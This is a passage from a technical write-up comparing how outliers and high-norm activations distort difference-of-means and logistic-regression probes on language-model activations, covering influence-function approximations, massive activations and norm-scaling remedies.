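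Collapse matters more when the penalty can set weights to exactly zero. In *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, Chi and Scott (2018) fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty (proportional to the sum of the absolute weights) to data with one informative input and 999 noise inputs. Adding 5 and then 10 outliers made the informative input's weight hard to distinguish from the weights on the noise. A sparse probe could lose a relevant coordinate this way.

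### How much the error rate rises

A change in the probe matters for detection only if it changes the classifications. Joossens (2006), in *Robust Discriminant Analysis*, derived the influence of a training example on the error rate for two Gaussian classes with equal covariance. The ordinary influence function is zero because logistic regression reaches the lowest possible error rate with unlimited clean data, and the first derivative at a minimum is zero. The error therefore rises with the square of the outlier's share of the data. Doubling the dataset cuts one outlier's effect on the error rate to about a quarter, as long as the effect is small.

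The second-order influence also depends on the outlier's side. For logistic regression, correct-side outliers have almost no effect on the error rate, while the effect of wrong-side outliers has no limit in this approximation. Joossens also found that a wrong-side outlier does less damage when it lies close to the line through the two class means. In the 20-point example, such an outlier first shortens w without turning it. With the boundary at a score of zero, the refitted probe classifies 80 percent of the original points correctly until the outlier passes (−12, 0), when the accuracy drops to 20 percent.

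Joossens saw a similar delay in the breathing data after adding one negative case with both log inputs equal to s. At s = 4, far outside the range of the other cases, the error rate had barely changed, but by s = 10 it had risen to about 50 percent.

Larger simulations compared logistic regression with Fisher's linear discriminant, the covariance-corrected probe. Each training set had 200 examples in three dimensions, plus 10 outliers with positive labels on the negative side. The table gives the average error rates on clean test data for equally common classes.

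| Distance between class means | Probe | No outliers | Moderate outliers | Extreme outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | Logistic regression | 31.5% | 36.6% | 49.4% |
| 1 standard deviation | Covariance-corrected | 31.5% | 36.6% | 49.0% |
| 3 standard deviations | Logistic regression | 7.0% | 19.8% | 36.0% |
| 3 standard deviations | Covariance-corrected | 6.9% | 19.8% | 36.0% |

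The bounded residual gives logistic regression no advantage here, probably because distant outliers on the wrong side push both probes towards the same direction, perpendicular to the outliers. Joossens did not test the plain difference of means, nor outliers on the correct side in these simulations.

Even outliers on the correct side can raise the error rate of the difference-of-means probe, because they can turn θ. If two spherical Gaussian classes have means three standard deviations apart, a probe along the line between the means misclassifies 6.7 percent of new examples. Turning the probe by 48 degrees, as adding (60, 80) turned θ, raises the error rate to 15.8 percent, even with the best possible threshold.

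### The reputation of logistic regression

Decades of work in robust statistics may seem to contradict the claim that logistic regression resists high-norm activations. Basu and colleagues call it well known that outliers can severely affect the fit. In *Conditionally Unbiased Bounded Influence Estimation in General Regression Models*, Künsch, Stefanski and Carroll give the usual reason: the gradient of an example's loss is proportional to its input vector x, so the example's influence is unbounded.

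That statement is correct in the worst case over all examples, which bad leverage points reach but correct-side examples do not. Robust statistics focuses on the worst case because a method meant to be safe must handle it, but a high-norm prompt in a probe dataset may not be a worst case.

Researchers who study outliers often include wrong-side examples without describing them that way. Victoria-Feser (2002), in *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, simulated datasets with two standard normal inputs and replaced the second input with 10 in a few examples, leaving their labels unchanged. In some settings, a single replacement biased the logistic coefficients. With true coefficients of −2 for the intercept and 1 and 3 for the inputs, an altered example has a typical score of 28. Under the model, a score this high makes a positive label almost certain, but about 60 percent of the examples had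 negative labels. Most of the altered examples were therefore bad leverage points.

The bias was generally smaller with coefficients of 2, 3 and 1. Victoria-Feser had no explanation for how strongly the results depended on the coefficients. This may be partly because only about 28 percent of examples in the second setting had negative labels, so fewer of the altered examples ended up on the wrong side.

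These studies compare ordinary logistic regression with robust versions of it, which do better when there are bad leverage points. This doesn't imply that the difference of means would also do better, since a single example's influence on it is unbounded on both sides.

The effect of a high-norm prompt on a probe depends as much on its label as on its norm. The prompt can damage either probe if its label is wrong, or if its label is correct but the concept direction fails to predict it. If the logistic probe already classifies the prompt correctly and confidently, the prompt can seriously distort only the difference of means.

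### Examples of ordinary length

Logistic regression is less sensitive to long activations, but it is not necessarily more stable overall. Because of the factor H⁻¹, an example of ordinary length can turn the probe a long way if it lies along a direction in which the training activations barely vary.

If the second coordinate of the 20 points is ±0.1 instead of ±1, the probes are the same as before, but H has the diagonal entries 3.2 and 0.032. A positive example added at (0, 1) has about the same norm as the other points. It turns the difference of means by 4.5 degrees. It turns the refitted logistic probe by 60 degrees, because that probe's second weight rises to 2.47. This is the earlier case of (0, 10) in different units. The unpenalised fit adapts to the scale of each coordinate, so the example counts as ten times the usual size along the second axis.

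A penalty limits this effect, but with λ = 1 the logistic probe still turns by about 20 degrees, more than four times as far as the difference of means. Standardising the coordinates first would make the new example long, so the difference of means would react to it more strongly.

The 60-degree turn also harms detection less than the angle suggests, though the full rotation matters for steering. The second coordinate of the original points is only ±0.1, so their scores change by about 0.25, compared with a gap of 2.8 between the two sides.

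Measurements on language models suggest that logistic directions can be much less stable than mean differences. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split the topics in a dataset into halves 20 times, fitted both kinds of direction on each half, and compared the resulting directions using cosine similarity. For English text, using last-token activations, the similarity was 0.86 for mean differences and 0.52 for logistic weights in one model, and 0.88 and 0.68 in another. In Hausa, the first model's similarities were 0.71 and 0.30. In Yoruba, neither method gave a reliable direction (0.11 and −0.02).

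The comparison converted the logistic weights back to raw coordinates, so a difference in units does not explain the gap. But it used one fixed penalty and did not repeat the test at layers chosen to make the logistic probe stable. A stronger penalty might narrow the gap, since it moves the logistic direction towards a difference of means. Splitting a dataset also changes half of the examples at once, most of them presumably of ordinary norm, so the result measures general sampling noise rather than the effect of a single high-norm prompt.

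## How uneven are activation norms, and do long activations distort real probes?

A long activation can distort a probe only if it is in the training set. In most language models that have been measured, activations at the last token of a prompt all have similar norms. Elsewhere in the prompt, one token's activation can be hundreds of times as long as the others.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) reports the coefficient of variation of activation lengths (their standard deviation divided by their mean) for seven models on text from ten corpora. The table gives the average over the corpora at a layer three quarters of the way through each model.

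| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |

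At the last prompt token, the coefficient of variation of activation norms is between 6 and 9 percent for every model except Gemma. This limits how long any one activation can be, because none of n numbers can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from their mean. If 500 activations have a coefficient of variation of 8 percent, the longest is at most 2.8 times the average length. At Gemma's 52.7 percent, it could be almost 13 times the average.

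A coefficient of variation of about 53 percent is not enough to tell whether Gemma has such outliers. It would result if one activation in 20 were 3.8 times as long as the rest, but also if the lengths were spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.9 times the average, with no single prompt standing out.

How much activation lengths vary also depends on the type of text, and the pattern differs between models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, last-token activation lengths vary most on news articles (13.2 percent) and least on biomedical questions (5.2 percent). In Gemma, they vary most on scientific papers (88.1 percent), and news articles have the second-lowest variation (21.3 percent). A probe dataset that combines several sources could have more uneven activation lengths than any single source if the sources' average lengths differ.

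Activations get longer with depth, but their lengths vary less in relative terms. In all seven models, last-token lengths vary least after the final layer. Gemma's vary widely at most other layers. Aparin and Gaintseva tentatively attribute this to where the model applies normalisation.

### Massive activations

The figures for all prompt tokens are much higher, largely because of the first token. If every prompt had 100 tokens and only the first had an unusually long activation, that activation would have to be 94 times as long as the others to produce Qwen2.5-7B's figure of 479 percent.

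These lengths come from massive activations, meaning very large values in single coordinates rather than whole vectors. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that typically fewer than ten coordinates reach values several orders of magnitude above the rest, and that these values arise in the early layers, stay roughly constant through the middle of the network and shrink in the last few layers. It adds that they often occur at the first token, a full stop or a newline.

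Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how this happens. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which draws on the token itself and earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's running vector. In one or two early feed-forward blocks, the output on a few coordinates grows with the square of the input's component along a particular trigger direction, so a token that aligns with this direction gets enormous values on those coordinates. Most later blocks add far smaller amounts, so the values persist until one or more late blocks add nearly opposite ones. In Llama 2 7B, the enormous values last from the 4th to the 62nd of 64 blocks, which covers almost every layer where one might fit a probe.

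The first token aligns with the trigger direction because it can attend only to itself. Its attention block therefore reduces to the same linear map for every prompt, which turns the token's vector towards that direction. Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary item of seven models in first position, and in each model more than 98 percent of the items produced massive activations. Full stops and newlines behave similarly because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

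The resulting vectors are almost identical, since the same coordinates grow in nearly fixed proportions. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B kept nearly the same direction across different inputs. That vector becomes hundreds or thousands of times larger than the other tokens' vectors at a single layer, the seventh.

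Because the vectors are so similar, we can work out their effect on a difference-of-means probe. Let M be the common vector that massive activations add, and suppose that k₊ of the n₊ positive examples and k₋ of the n₋ negative ones contain it. Then θ changes by

(k₊/n₊ − k₋/n₋)·M.

M cancels if the same share of examples contains it in both classes, as when every example does. The problem arises when only a few examples contain it. Suppose each class has 250 examples, M has length 10,000, and M is present in six positive and four negative examples. It then shifts θ by 80, and deleting any one of those ten examples moves θ by about 40. If ordinary activations have length 100, the class means might be only 30 apart without M, so M would dominate the direction.

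The ten examples have mixed labels, so a logistic probe fitted to the same data would have a weight close to zero along M, as with the paired outliers of Croux and colleagues.

The size of massive activations depends on the model's design and training. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters. In the standard version, the largest coordinate reached 3,818. Normalising each block's output as well as its input reduced this to 520 without making the model worse at predicting text, while training without weight decay raised it to 12,275. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), the largest coordinate of a small model, averaged over layers, grew from 8.7 to 320 during training. With gated attention, which lets the model scale down the output of its attention blocks, this average never exceeded 69.4.

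Gemma 2 also normalises the output of each block. This may explain why its activation norms vary the least of the seven models across all prompt tokens, even though they vary by far the most at the last token. Last-token probes can therefore need checking for examples with long activations even when a model's massive activations are modest.

### Which tokens enter the probe's data

Many researchers take activations only from the last token of the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this, then standardises the activations before fitting a logistic probe. If all the prompts end in the same words, every activation comes from the same token, which removes one source of uneven norms.

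Marks and Tegmark took their activations at the full stop, which needs more care because it is a delimiter. Massive activations could change θ's direction a lot if they occurred at only some of the full stops in the dataset, whereas they would mostly cancel if they occurred at all of them. Plotting the activations' lengths before fitting would show whether they are uneven in this way.

Excluding the first token usually loses no information about the text. Many models start every input with the same special token, and *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) points out that its activation cannot depend on the text that follows. The same paper studies models that replace some attention layers with a linear variant that takes less compute. In these models, the token with the largest activation changes more often from one layer to the next, so excluding the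 first token may not be enough.

Averaging activations over a whole prompt includes the first token again. If its activation has norm 10,000, it contributes a vector of norm 1,000 to the average of a 10-token prompt, but only 100 to that of a 100-token prompt, so shorter prompts have averages with larger norms. If one class has shorter prompts, θ partly measures prompt length.

Bajwa and Poesio average the tokens' scores instead of their activations. With a linear probe, the average score equals the score of the average activation, so this does not remove the effect of a massive activation on a verdict. That effect depends on which tokens the average includes. Their probe that learns how to weight tokens could in principle learn to ignore the first token.

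### Probes with and without length

Aparin and Gaintseva also tested whether activation length helps a probe detect a concept. For each of the seven models and four datasets (one on truthfulness, two on sentiment and one on toxicity), they trained three linear probes. The first used the raw activations, the second used activations rescaled to unit length, and the third used only the length.

| Probe input | Average accuracy | Range over the 28 combinations |
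|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 81.4% | 57.6–92.8% |
| Activations of length one | 81.4% | 58.4–93.0% |
| Length only | 51.9% | 45.2–57.9% |

Removing the length never changed the accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points, and length alone was barely better than guessing.

This is weak evidence about outliers for six of the models. Their last-token activations already have similar lengths, so rescaling them to length one is almost the same as dividing them all by one constant. Gemma is a better test because its lengths vary widely. Rescaling raised its accuracy by 0.8 points on truthfulness and lowered it by 0.6 to 0.9 points on the other three datasets. Gemma's probes were 58 to 75 percent accurate, compared with 82 to 93 percent for the similarly sized Llama model. Uneven lengths probably don't explain this gap, since removing them changed Gemma's accuracy by less than one point on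 each dataset.

The experiment does not show which kind of probe is more robust, because the paper does not specify how its linear probes were fitted. Accuracy also would not reveal whether a probe had rotated towards directions in which the activations barely vary, though such a rotation can matter for steering.

Some evidence is specific to logistic regression. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two sets of invented names, one after the other. Logistic probes could then detect which set a name came from. At some token positions, activations for the second set tended to be longer, so the probes might have measured only length.

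To check this, the researchers sorted the activations into bins by length and five other statistics, such as the largest coordinate. They then discarded examples until each bin contained the same number from each class. Compared with discarding as many examples at random, this clearly changed probe accuracy at only two of the last ten token positions. At another position, the two classes already had the same distribution of lengths, and accuracy was still about 70 percent.

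The balancing was meant to remove a systematic difference between the classes, but it probably also removed isolated outliers. A very long activation is likely to be in a bin with no counterpart from the other class, in which case the procedure discards it. Such examples therefore don't seem to have helped or harmed the logistic probes much.

### Long difference vectors in Gemma 3

The most direct evidence that long vectors distort a mean-based direction comes from steering. Robertson and colleagues studied 20 concepts, such as humour, flattery and a fixation on the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, a model answered 100 questions under five pairs of opposing instructions. For each question and pair, they subtracted the average activation of one response from that of the other, which gave 500 vectors per concept. These averages cover only the response, so they exclude the first token of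 the prompt.

The researchers compared the plain mean of the 500 vectors with the mean after scaling each vector to length one. For each version, they searched for the best layer and steering strength. A score from 0 to 100, based on another language model's judgments, reflected both how strongly the steered text expressed the concept and how coherent it was.

On Gemma 3 27B, giving the vectors equal lengths improved the score for 12 of the 20 concepts, and no concept lost more than one point. The largest gain, 6.54 points, was for the Golden Gate Bridge, the concept where a few vectors were about ten times as long as the rest.

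Twelve improvements out of 20 are weak evidence on their own, because 12 or more would occur about a quarter of the time even if equal lengths made no difference. Stronger evidence is that the gains were larger for concepts whose vectors varied more in length. The correlation was 0.65, so variation in length accounts for about 42 percent of the variance in the gains. This pattern would be expected if long vectors had pulled the plain mean away from the direction that most vectors share.

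The relationship did not hold for Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.3 70B, where the lengths varied less. On the Llama model, the plain mean was best for 14 of the 20 concepts and the equal-length mean for five. On Gemma 3 27B, the plain mean was best for five and the equal-length mean for eight. A third method, which averages only the instruction pairs that agree with one another, was best for the remaining concepts.

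Robertson and colleagues therefore recommend scaling activation vectors to equal length only for Gemma 3 27B. Long vectors seem to cause problems for averaging only with particular models and concepts.

The study measures steering, not classification, and a direction that steers worse may still detect a concept just as accurately. The long vectors are also differences between paired responses. Two very long activations can have a short difference, so the result does not show what happens when a single long activation enters one of the classes. The study did not include a logistic probe for comparison.

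### Accuracy under a change of style

Comparisons of the two probes' accuracy are easier to find, but they reveal little about long activations. For example, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* used a language model to rewrite 500 medical exam questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, in four styles. The study trained both probes on activations from four models, using 400 of the questions in textbook style. The logistic probe had an L2 penalty with C = 1.

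The table gives the average AUROC over the four models.

| Style of the test text | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.776 | 0.754 |
| Patient's account | 0.737 | 0.723 |
| Clinical note | 0.673 | 0.731 |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 0.690 |

The difference-of-means probe was clearly ahead of logistic regression only on clinical notes, which consist of abbreviations and sentence fragments. It scored higher there in all four models, by 0.033 to 0.112. The scores for the three new styles include questions the probes had seen in textbook style. On unseen questions alone, the average lead on clinical notes was 0.070. Both probes used the layer where logistic regression had performed best on textbook text, which if anything favoured logistic regression.

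The clinical notes were in the test data, not the training data, so they had no influence on either probe, even if their activations were unusually long and the difference of means handles long activations better. At most, the length of a note's activation affected that note's own score, since doubling an activation doubles its inner product with the probe.

The researchers suggest instead that the L2 penalty made the logistic probe rely too heavily on textbook text, but they did not test this by varying the penalty. Algebraically, a stronger penalty moves the logistic direction towards the difference of means, so if the difference of means works better on clinical notes, a stronger penalty might well help rather than hurt. Another possible cause is the factor H⁻¹, which adapts the logistic probe to the variances of textbook activations. Activations from clinical notes may vary along different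 directions.

Any accuracy gap between the two probes reflects both such effects and the effect of long training examples. Isolating the effect of long examples would require keeping the test data and probe settings constant and changing only those examples.

### Norm and influence on the same activations

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) comes closer to the question of influence. It studies how much a direction changes when one draws a new random sample of N examples for one class and keeps the other class fixed. For the difference of means, the total variance of θ is

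tr(Σ)/N,

where Σ is the covariance of the sampled class and tr(Σ), the sum of its diagonal entries, is the average squared distance of an activation from its mean. The variance also falls in proportion to 1/N for the two other classifiers in the paper.

Because the distances are squared, a few distant examples can account for most of this variance. If 2 percent of the activations lie ten times as far from the mean as the rest, they contribute two thirds of the total. The variance is then about three times what it would be without outliers, as if the sample were a third of its size. The formula describes the whole sample, so it doesn't identify which examples moved a particular probe.

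None of these studies removes examples one at a time, refits both probes on the same activations and compares the changes with the norms of the examples' activations. A search of 2025 and 2026 preprints found no other study that does. The claim that long activations move the difference of means more than the logistic probe therefore rests on algebra and on data from outside language models.

The biggest unknown is where long activations lie relative to the logistic probe's boundary, which determines how large logistic regression's advantage is. The near-chance accuracy of length-only probes suggests that long activations are about equally common in both classes, but it doesn't show which side of the boundary they fall on.

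## Do the influence formulas predict what refitting shows?

For a difference-of-means probe, the deletion formula and refitting give the same answer, whether you remove one example or a hundred. If they disagree, either the code contains an error or the refit repeated a preprocessing step, such as standardisation, that the formula held constant. For a logistic-regression probe, the formulas are approximations, and their estimates can be nearly exact or several times too small, depending on the formula, the penalty and the examples removed.

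### Why first-order estimates fall short

The first-order estimate equals the Newton estimate multiplied by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the removed example's leverage. It is smaller because it still includes that example's contribution to the curvature H. The Newton estimate has a different error, which arises when removing the example changes the scores of the other examples.

An artificial case separates the two errors. Suppose that 500 activations with 4,096 coordinates are all at right angles to one another and all have squared length 4,096, the average for standardised activations. A logistic probe without an intercept is then w = Σⱼ (yⱼ − pⱼ)xⱼ/λ, and each term affects only its own example's score. Removing an example subtracts its term and leaves every other score unchanged. The Newton estimate gives exactly this change at any leverage, but the first-order estimate can be far too small:

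| Penalty λ | Fitted probability of the correct label | Leverage | Share of the true change in the first-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.87 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.82 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.935 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 0.44 | 56% |
| 100,000 | 0.505 | 0.01 | 99% |

Real activations share directions, which lowers their leverage. The leverages sum to at most the number of directions along which the data's curvature is not negligible compared with λ. If there are about 100 such directions, the average leverage across 500 prompts is at most 0.2, and the first-order estimate captures at least 80 percent of a typical effect. But a prompt whose activation points in a direction that no other prompt shares could have a leverage near 0.8. The first-order estimate would understate its influence about fivefold and might rank it below more ordinary prompts.

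This problem can occur with outliers even in two dimensions. In the earlier 20-point example, removing the added outlier at (0, 10) and refitting turns the probe back by 10 degrees. The first-order estimate is 3 degrees, and the Newton estimate is 10.2 degrees.

### What high-dimensional theory establishes

Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Newfluence* that the factor 1 − h persists in large datasets if the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples. The first-order estimate of an example's effect on a test loss is then 1 − h times the true effect, up to a smaller error. They assume Gaussian inputs, a smooth convex loss and a strongly convex penalty.

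They also simulated logistic regressions with 250 to 1,000 examples and twice as many dimensions as examples. With a weak penalty, the leverages averaged 0.69, so the first-order formula captured less than a third of a typical effect. It still ranked the training examples fairly well. Its rank correlation with the true effects (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders) was 0.88, compared with 0.99 to 1.00 for the Newton version. With a penalty 1,000 times as strong, the leverages averaged about 0.05 and both formulas ranked the examples perfectly.

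Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, derives the whole distribution of deletion effects in the same regime. The main theorem assumes that

- the coordinates are independent standard Gaussians,
- the label depends only on the input's position along one true direction,
- the loss is convex and smooth, with an L2 penalty, and
- the ratio of examples to dimensions stays fixed as both grow.

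Here, an example's influence is n times the squared length of its deletion effect. For the logistic loss, the limiting formula for influence simplifies to a constant times the square of the example's residual, so misclassified examples have the most influence, and average influence falls with distance from the boundary. Simulations with 3,000 and 4,000 dimensions, and twice as many examples as dimensions, agreed well with the theory. Cui found a similar pattern for handwritten digits and chest X-rays, using neural network features and measuring how much adding an artificial example changed the test error.

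The theorem supports the role of the residual but does not cover high-norm prompts. The lengths of vectors with 4,000 independent Gaussian coordinates have a standard deviation of only about 1 percent, so length cannot affect the ranking. Cui also leaves removing groups as an open problem.

### Removing groups

In 2019, *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* tested first-order estimates on removals much larger than a single example. For each of five datasets, the researchers built 1,700 groups containing 0.25 to 25 percent of the training examples and refitted a logistic regression without each group. They chose many of the groups to be coherent, such as examples with similar features or with a large influence on the same test point. The estimated and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the estimates were usually too small. A Newton step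 for the whole group, which leaves all its members out of H, was much more accurate.

The researchers could not fully explain the high correlation, and they constructed artificial data in which the first-order and Newton estimates had opposite signs. They also derived that, for a group of k copies of one example, each with leverage h, the Newton estimate is 1/(1 − kh) times the first-order one. If each copy has a leverage of 0.15, this factor is 1.18 for removing one copy and 4 for removing five.

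A group Newton step needs a new matrix inverse, or an equivalent correction, for every group. It also isn't a sum of separate contributions, so one can't find the most influential group by sorting the examples. The rescaled influence functions of Rubinstein and Hopkins avoid both problems:

1. Fit the model and compute H once.
2. Compute each example's first-order estimate and its leverage hᵢ.
3. Divide the estimate by 1 − hᵢ, which gives the Newton estimate for removing that example alone.
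4. Add up the results for all the examples in the group.

*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) had already described the same sum as an additive one-step Newton approximation.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on logistic regressions with a mild L2 penalty. The inputs were word counts for emails and features from frozen neural networks for images and sounds.

| Dataset | Task | Dimensions | Examples | Dimensions per example |
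|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | Natural or artificial sounds | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
| CatDog | Cats or dogs | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| AutoTruck | Cars or trucks | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| DogFish | Dogs or fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 |
| Enron | Spam or ordinary email | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |

When random, clustered or highly influential groups of 0.1 to 5 percent of the examples were removed and the model was refitted, the rescaled estimates were close to the refitted results in almost every case, with some visible errors on the ESC-50 dataset. The first-order estimates were usually too small.

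On CatDog, the first-order estimates put the groups in the wrong order because the size of the error depended on how the researchers had chosen the group. This suggests why the 2019 correlations were so high. If all examples have similar leverage, the first-order formula shrinks every effect by about the same factor, which preserves the order.

Reducing the size of a film-review dataset with 512 dimensions made the first-order estimates worse, while the rescaled ones mostly remained accurate. Strengthening the penalty on DogFish made the two estimates converge. The researchers also added mislabelled images to the AutoTruck training data, one at a time. The first-order formula understated the effect of removing such an image, and the rescaled version came much closer.

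In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), the same researchers multiply the sum by a second factor, n/(n − k), where k is the number of removed examples. The factor resembles the group correction for a class mean. Removing a random twentieth of the data lowers the data's curvature by about a twentieth in every direction, but each Newton estimate accounts for the loss of only one example. The factor made the estimates substantially more accurate for random removals, both from 65,536 simulated examples with 512 dimensions and from the film reviews.

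The second factor works less well for a probe whose curvature comes mostly from the penalty, because removing data does not weaken the penalty. In the case with perpendicular activations, the sum of the individual Newton estimates is already exact for any group, so multiplying it by n/(n − k) would overshoot by about 5 percent after removing a twentieth of the prompts.

Rubinstein and Hopkins also prove how fast the errors shrink for logistic regression with Gaussian inputs. For k random removals in d dimensions, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the average error of the group Newton step is proportional to

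kd/n²,

and the average gap between the Newton and first-order estimates is proportional to

(k^(3/2)·d^(1/2) + k^(1/2)·d^(3/2))/n².

Removing one typical example changes the weights by about √d/n in this setting. As a fraction of that change, the Newton error is about √d/n and the first-order error is about d/n, which explains why the Newton step is better. However, the theorem requires k and d to be much smaller than √n, so its guarantee doesn't cover ordinary probes. A probe with 4,096 dimensions would need n to be far above 16.8 million.

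### When the Newton estimate is good enough

A probe fitted to 500 prompts with 4,096 coordinates each has about eight dimensions per example, seven times as many as DogFish. The published experiments therefore don't show directly how accurate the Newton estimate is for such a probe, but one can check its accuracy from the estimate itself.

We can check the accuracy of the Newton estimate by adding the estimated change to w and computing how far the scores of the remaining training examples move. If a score moves by a small amount s, the example's weight p(1 − p) changes by at most about a fraction s of its value. If no score moves by more than 0.1, no weight in H changes by more than about 10 percent, and the relative error of the Newton estimate should also be at most about 10 percent.

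In the earlier example with ten identical prompts, the Newton estimate was 4 percent too large when the estimated shift was 0.14, and 20 percent too small when it was 0.56.

For a single correctly labelled prompt, the Newton estimate will often pass this test even at high leverage. Refitting is safer when

- the estimate moves some of the remaining scores by several tenths or more,
- the group contains near-duplicates, or many prompts that push the probe the same way,
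- removing examples might change the selected penalty, or
- the size of the effect is itself a result to report.

Refitting a small probe takes little compute, so the Newton estimate is mainly useful for large searches. Deleting each of 500 prompts in turn for 20 concepts at 32 layers would take 320,000 refits. The Newton formula can screen all of these cases, so only the largest effects need to be confirmed by refitting.

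A good estimate of the new weights can still give a poor estimate of the loss. Dorseuil and colleagues give formulas for linear regression, where the Newton step finds the new weights exactly. At a leverage of 0.9, removing an example increases its own squared error by 99 times its original squared residual. Multiplying the exact change in weights by the slope of the loss gives only 18 times the original squared residual, and the fully first-order estimate gives 1.8 times. Updating the probe and recomputing the loss is therefore better than extrapolating the loss along its slope.

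Machine unlearning, which aims to erase an example's trace from a trained model, sets a stricter standard. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to hide any difference between the approximate and the refitted model. It finds that when dimensions and examples are comparable in number, one Newton step is not accurate enough to remove even one example, but two steps are. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) uses a different definition of certified removal and finds that one step is enough. Ranking prompts doesn't require meeting either standard, but a second Newton step is a useful check because its length is roughly the error left by the first.

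### A common scale for the two probes

The raw changes in θ and w are not comparable because the two vectors have different units. Multiplying all activations by 10 makes θ and its deletion effects ten times as long, but makes an unpenalised w and its deletion effects a tenth as long.

The penalty also changes the scale. With 250 examples per class, a penalty of 1,000,000 is large enough to make w almost a multiple of θ. Deleting one example then moves θ about 8,000 times as far as it moves w, but turns both probes by almost the same angle.

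Measuring the angle between the old and new directions avoids both problems, as long as both probes are in raw coordinates. This measure suits probes used for steering, where the relative change in length can matter too.

For detection, the change in held-out scores is more informative. For each fitted probe, subtract the mean of its scores on a fixed set of held-out prompts and divide by their standard deviation. If the old and new scores have correlation ρ, the root-mean-square change in the standardised scores is

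√(2(1 − ρ)).

A correlation of 0.99 therefore corresponds to a typical change of 0.14 standard deviations. The correlation changes little when a probe rotates towards directions in which the held-out activations barely vary. It also doesn't change when all the scores shift by the same amount, so the error rate at each probe's own threshold needs a separate check.

### A refitting check

The following procedure tests the formulas and compares the two probes on the same data:

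1. Set aside held-out prompts, choose the layer and penalty, and fit both probes to all the training prompts.
2. Rank the training prompts separately for each probe by the predicted angle or the predicted change in held-out scores. Use the exact formula for the difference of means and the Newton estimate for logistic regression.
3. Take the top five prompts from each ranking. Refit both probes without one set of five, then without the other.
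4. Draw a few hundred random sets with the same number of prompts from each class, and refit both probes without each set.
5. For every refit, record the angle, the standardised score change, the held-out AUROC and the error rate. Compare the angles and score changes with the predicted ones.

The random sets show how much removing five ordinary prompts moves each probe. If a logistic probe turns by 5 degrees without its top five prompts and by 4 degrees without a random five, the top five are not exceptional.

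Removing the top-ranked prompts should usually move the probe more than removing random ones, even in a dataset without outliers, because the ranking selects for large effects. For the difference of means, if five prompts from one class have deviations of typical length, removing them moves θ at most about √5 ≈ 2.2 times as far as removing a typical random five from that class. The maximum occurs when all five deviations point the same way. A larger ratio means that at least one of the removed prompts has an unusually long deviation.

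Refitting both probes without the same prompts helps identify the cause. If the difference of means turns far more than in the random refits and the logistic probe does not, the prompts probably have long activations that the logistic probe already classifies confidently. If only the logistic probe turns unusually far, the likely causes are a wrong label or a direction that few other prompts share. If both turn unusually far, it is worth reading the prompts and checking their labels before deciding whether to keep them.

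## How can the influence of high-norm prompts be limited?

If only a few prompts stand out, the simplest remedy is to read them, correct any wrong labels and refit the probe. If the dataset is too large to read, one can change how the probe is fitted. Removing an example with activation x from a class of n examples with mean μ moves a difference-of-means probe by (x − μ)/(n − 1). Shortening the deviation x − μ or replacing the mean with a more robust centre can limit this influence. For a logistic-regression probe, one can shorten the activation or give less weight to examples with large residuals.

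### Scaling every activation to length one

Dividing each activation by its own length puts all of them on a sphere of radius 1. The class mean then has a length of at most 1, so no deviation can exceed 2, and the deletion effect is at most

2/(n − 1).

For a class of 250, this is 0.008. In the earlier example with massive activations, ten vectors of length about 10,000 shifted θ by 80, although the class means were only 30 apart. After scaling, the ordinary class means are about 0.3 apart, and the ten vectors shift θ by about 0.01.

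Scaling an activation corrects an unusual length but not an unusual direction. The two activations compared earlier, at 5 and 60 degrees to the class mean, had deviations of 9 and 87. After scaling, the deviations are about 0.09 and 1, so the second activation still moves the probe more than ten times as far as the first.

The cap also limits an example's influence less when θ is short. θ is short if all activations share a large common vector, because scaling then squeezes them into a small region of the sphere. With θ of length 0.1 and a class of 250 examples, an example at the cap can turn the probe by almost 5 degrees. Subtracting the overall mean before scaling spreads the activations out, but the scaling then magnifies those that were close to the mean.

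In a logistic probe without an intercept, the penalised loss curves upwards at a rate of at least λ in every direction. Deleting an example therefore moves w by at most

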